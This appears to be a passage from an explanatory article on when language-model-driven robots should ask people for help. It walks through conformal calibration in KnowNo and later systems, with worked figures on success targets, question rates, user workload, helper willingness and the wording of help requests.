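In a system called KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The software adds a fifth option, that the right step isn't on the list. The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

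Engineers calibrate the system before the robot starts work. Suppose they collect nine instructions, label the correct action for each, and find that the model's confidence in the correct action was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. They want the robot to succeed at least 80% of the time, so they multiply 0.8 by 10, which is one more than the number of examples. The result is 8, so they use the eighth-highest confidence, 0.35, as the cutoff.

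From then on, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.35. If it gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one, it keeps both and asks which to use. If the owner says "the plastic bowl" and that option's confidence is 0.93, the robot keeps only that option and acts. It also asks for help if no option reaches the cutoff.

This works because the new instruction comes from the same source as the nine old ones, so when engineers rank all ten by the model's confidence in the correct action, the new one is equally likely to land in any position. It has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, in which case the correct action reaches the cutoff and the robot keeps it. The robot then either does that action or offers it to the owner, who picks it.

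In general, with *N* examples and a permitted failure rate of ε, engineers score each example as 1 minus the confidence in its correct action. They sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as *q*. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. In the example, *q* is 0.65.

A stricter target leads to more questions. For 90% success, the engineers would have to lower the cutoff to the ninth-highest confidence, 0.10. If the model gave 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.12 to the metal one, both would be above the cutoff and the robot would ask, whereas with the 80% target it would have gone ahead.

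Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They made the cutoff slightly stricter so that 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn would give at least the chosen success rate. For multi-step tasks, they scored each example by the step with the lowest confidence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

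The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration examples, the description of the scene is accurate, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the action. The last condition was not always met when Ren and colleagues had a mobile robot put objects away or throw them out in an office kitchen. The target was 85%, and the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks.

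The guarantee holds even with a bad language model, because the robot then asks more questions. When the researchers repeated the kitchen test without the physical robot, using the older model GPT-3.5, the plans still met the target, but the system needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model.

The method doesn't limit how often the robot asks. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked, but it asked for help in 58% of its steps and in 92% of the trials. The researchers deliberately hid some of the preferences from the robot, so it would probably ask less often in a household.

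Conformal prediction keeps the average number of options as low as possible if the model's confidence scores match the true probabilities, but this doesn't always minimize the number of questions. A robot that keeps one option for the first instruction and five for the second asks once, while a robot that keeps three options for each asks twice, even though both average three options.

The method also doesn't account for *L* or *c*. With a single cutoff, the robot asks as readily about soup as about a metal bowl, even when its owner is on the phone. An engineer could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would need a separate set of calibration examples for them.

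### How often do newer systems ask?

Several later systems also aim for a chosen success rate but try to reach it with fewer or less demanding requests. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews some of this work, including a method that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult ones.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the language model to keep fewer possible actions. They recalculated the cutoff repeatedly during training and penalised the model when it kept another action as well as the correct one. They tested it in a simulated grid world, on missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. With a target of 95%, their model asked for help in 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% for a model with ordinary training.

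Their results also show how quickly the number of questions can rise with the target.

| Target | Missions completed correctly | Steps with a question | Missions with no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |

Raising the target from 85% to 95% would add 17 successes per 1,000 missions, but 424 more missions would include at least one question, or about 25 interrupted missions for each failure avoided. By the basic rule, the higher target is worthwhile only if a failed mission does at least 25 times as much harm as a question. That would be true if failure meant a ruined microwave, but not if it meant a minute of rework.

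Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish requests that take a person little effort from those that take more. Their software takes ten actions that the robot might perform, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks a clarifying question. If none fits, it asks for help, and a person takes the controls and shows it what to do.

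For example, the owner might tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The robot can ask whether they mean left or right. A question would be useless if the robot knew which hole they meant but couldn't get the block into it.

The researchers tested this on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins or fitted a block into a hole. They measured human effort as the share of time steps in which a person intervened, counting each question as one step. Their system needed human effort in 6% of steps for the cup and 5% for the block. A system that called for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed needed it in 16% and 26%. When a person watched and stepped in as they saw fit, the figures were 10% and 6%, but these exclude the effort of watching.

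A more recent robot, described in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), asked for help much more often. The paper covers models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Its software estimates how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's and asks for help if the estimate is above a cutoff.

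To choose the cutoff, the researchers ran complete tasks with many candidate cutoffs and counted the failures. If the true failure rate were 20%, for instance, a robot would have less than a 0.1% chance of failing eight or fewer of 100 tasks, so a result that good is strong evidence that the rate is lower. Among the cutoffs that passed this kind of test, they picked the one that led to the fewest requests, whereas KnowNo targets the number of options.

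The system reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type. With the model that needed the most help, it asked at 49% of decision points and raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised success only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments. The expert was another piece of software, which doesn't get tired of answering at every second step as most people would.

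| System | Task | Target success | Rate of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Sorting toy food | 75% | 58% of steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated grid world | 95% | 9.7% of steps |
| Yuan and colleagues | Moving a cup or block | 85% | 5–6% of time steps, including hands-on help |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated arm | 35–80% | 21–49% of decision points |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because a step can be anything from moving one square to sorting a piece of food. None of the four papers reports a measure of trust.

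A robot can also ask less by remembering what people tell it. Liu and colleagues saved the expert's corrections for the robot to consult later, and over successive rounds it asked less and succeeded more often. Under the basic rule, an answer that settles the same doubt on three occasions is worth three times as much as one that settles it once. The question about the soup would then save 32.4 seconds, more than the 25 seconds the interruption takes, so it would be worth asking.

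A robot might not need to ask some questions if it has a profile of its owner. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, had ten people choose what a robot should do in 1,800 scenes. The people often disagreed, and AI models predicted each person's choices better when they had a profile of that person. The reported improvement is probably too large, because it uses whichever version of the profile worked best for each person and model. The full profile also came from a 78-item questionnaire, which would take an owner about nine minutes at 7 seconds per item, so the profile would have to replace many questions before it saved any time.

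### What does a question cost the person?

The systems described so far estimate the robot's uncertainty but not how much effort answering takes the user. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) estimated both for a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot has six ways to pick up food with a fork. When a food is unfamiliar, the robot can try one or ask the user which to use.

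The researchers first ran an online study to help predict how tiring a robot's questions would be. It included 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with mobility limitations, and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. A supposed robot interrupted participants every minute or two while they did sums, transcribed videos or had nothing else to do. It asked them to name a food, draw a box around it, or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. Participants rated their workload after each question, and the researchers used the ratings to predict workload from the type and timing of recent questions.

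The robot weighs this prediction against its uncertainty about how to pick up the food. For each method, it estimates the chance of success, with a margin of error. It then subtracts a pessimistic estimate for the best method from an optimistic estimate for the second-best, and asks for help if the difference is greater than the predicted workload multiplied by a weight.

Suppose the best method has an estimated success rate of 0.70, give or take 0.20, and the second-best has 0.60, give or take 0.25. The top of the second-best method's range is 0.85 and the bottom of the best method's range is 0.50, a difference of 0.35. If workload has a weight of 0.5, the robot asks when it predicts a workload of 0.4, because 0.35 is more than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It doesn't ask when it predicts a workload of 0.8, because 0.35 is less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This rule is more cautious than the basic one because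 it uses a near-worst-case loss instead of an average loss.

Nineteen people, including one with multiple sclerosis, then tried the real robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The robot usually picked up the carrot and cantaloupe by itself and asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork. Its success was 26% higher than that of a version that never asked, and it increased workload 47% less than a version that always asked. Both differences were statistically significant. The version that always asked picked up slightly more food.

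Banerjee and colleagues did not measure trust. They asked how irritated, stressed and annoyed people felt, but left the answer out of their workload score, which combines mental demand, time pressure and effort. A robot using this score could therefore keep asking questions that are easy to answer but annoying. Participants had nothing else to do while the robot fed them, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would choose good moments to interrupt a conversation or a television programme.

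In the researchers' simulations, taking workload into account had a drawback. People with mobility limitations and the therapists reported slightly more workload on average than everyone else (0.40 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the robot used predictions based on their ratings, it asked about only 33% of foods and its average success rate per attempt was 34%, compared with 29% for a robot that never asked. With predictions based on everyone else's ratings, it asked about 87% of foods and its success rate was 67%.

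These figures are rough because they come from only three simulation runs. Still, the robot asked fewer questions of the people who most needed its help, and fed them less reliably as a result. Some of them might prefer to answer more questions and get more food. The participant with multiple sclerosis rated the workload as low whether or not the robot asked questions, perhaps because they often ask for help in daily life and are used to giving instructions. Letting users set the weight themselves would be better than inferring it from a group average.

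### Will the person help?

A feeding robot's user has a reason to answer, but a passer-by in an office may not. If only 30% of passers-by stop to help, and 90% of those helpers prevent the error, *r* is 0.27. The question about the soup would then save only 3.2 seconds on average, and the robot would also interrupt people who refuse to help.

*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) uses data from an online study to model how willing people are to help an office robot, accounting for differences between people and between situations. The model performed 1.5 times better than simpler ones. A robot that used it asked for help 1.2 times less often but received more help on average.

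This suggests that robots waste some requests on people who are unlikely to help. The published summary reports how much help the robot received, not whether people trusted it. It mentions annoyance as a reason to avoid asking too often, but a count of successful requests can't show whether the helpers were annoyed. A robot that learns who usually says yes may also keep asking the same person, who could end up handling all of its requests.

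Willingness is only part of *r*, since a willing person may not be able to do anything useful. Jiang and colleagues tested learned alerts on an exploring robot, using software that predicted whether help would lead to progress. That prediction covers both willingness and ability.

### Cheaper and clearer requests

Grouping questions should lower *c*, because the person has to return to their own task only once. If each answer takes 5 seconds and getting back to work takes 4.5, three separate questions take 28.5 seconds and three together take 19.5. But the robot may have to stand idle while it collects questions, and it may ask something that the first answer would have settled. People may also pay less attention to each question in a group. Ancker and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to accept a reminder when it arrived with others, although the study didn't measure trust and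 the reminders weren't questions from a robot.

Waiting for a pause also lowers *c*, but only if the robot can recognise one. In Hamid and colleagues' driverless-car experiment, better-timed announcements felt less intrusive but left trust unchanged. People can choose the timing themselves by inviting questions, as most of Simon's teachers preferred to do, but that works only when the robot's problem can wait.

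Giving a reason makes a request slightly longer, so it's worth doing only if it increases *r* or makes people happier to answer. Cameron and colleagues found that people liked a robot more when it admitted it couldn't reach the lift buttons, with no significant change in trust. They didn't test whether the admission got the robot more help.

Wording may matter most when the robot needs somebody to do something for it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of help requests in an online game. Sixty-two people played a robot that had failed and wrote the requests, such as asking for two particular parts to be connected. Another 178 people tried to follow them. Some helpers could see useful information, such as labels on the parts, and others couldn't. For 321 requests, the researchers could compare both kinds of helper on the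 same wording. Helpers with the information succeeded 77% of the time, and those without it 60%.

The difference was largest when helpers had to connect two parts with invented names.

| What the request contained | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the parts only | 89% | 7% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour | 94% | 58% |
| Visible features only | 86% | 69% |

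Suppose a stuck robot will lose ten minutes unless somebody repairs it, and trying to help takes two minutes. If the helper has no labels to go by, a request that only names the parts saves an average of 0.07 × 600 = 42 seconds. That is less than the time the helper spends, so the request isn't worth making. A request that also describes the parts saves an average of 348 seconds. Adding a description did no apparent harm to helpers who had the labels, so a robot that doesn't know whether its helper has them should probably give both the name and the description.

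The people who wrote the requests chose what to include, so the better requests may have been clearer in other ways too. The explanation is still plausible, because nobody can find a part from a made-up name without a label or a description. Helpers also reported less workload when they found a request clearer. Ekpo and colleagues did not measure trust, so it is possible that a better description gets a robot more help without making it seem more trustworthy.

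The problem remained when language models wrote the requests. Helpers who followed requests from three recent models succeeded 74% of the time with the extra information and 58% without it. The models wrote one version for both groups, and the researchers did not test whether they could adapt it to a particular reader. Helpers in the game also couldn't reply. Someone beside a real robot could ask what a part looks like, which would clear up some badly worded requests but take more of that person's time.
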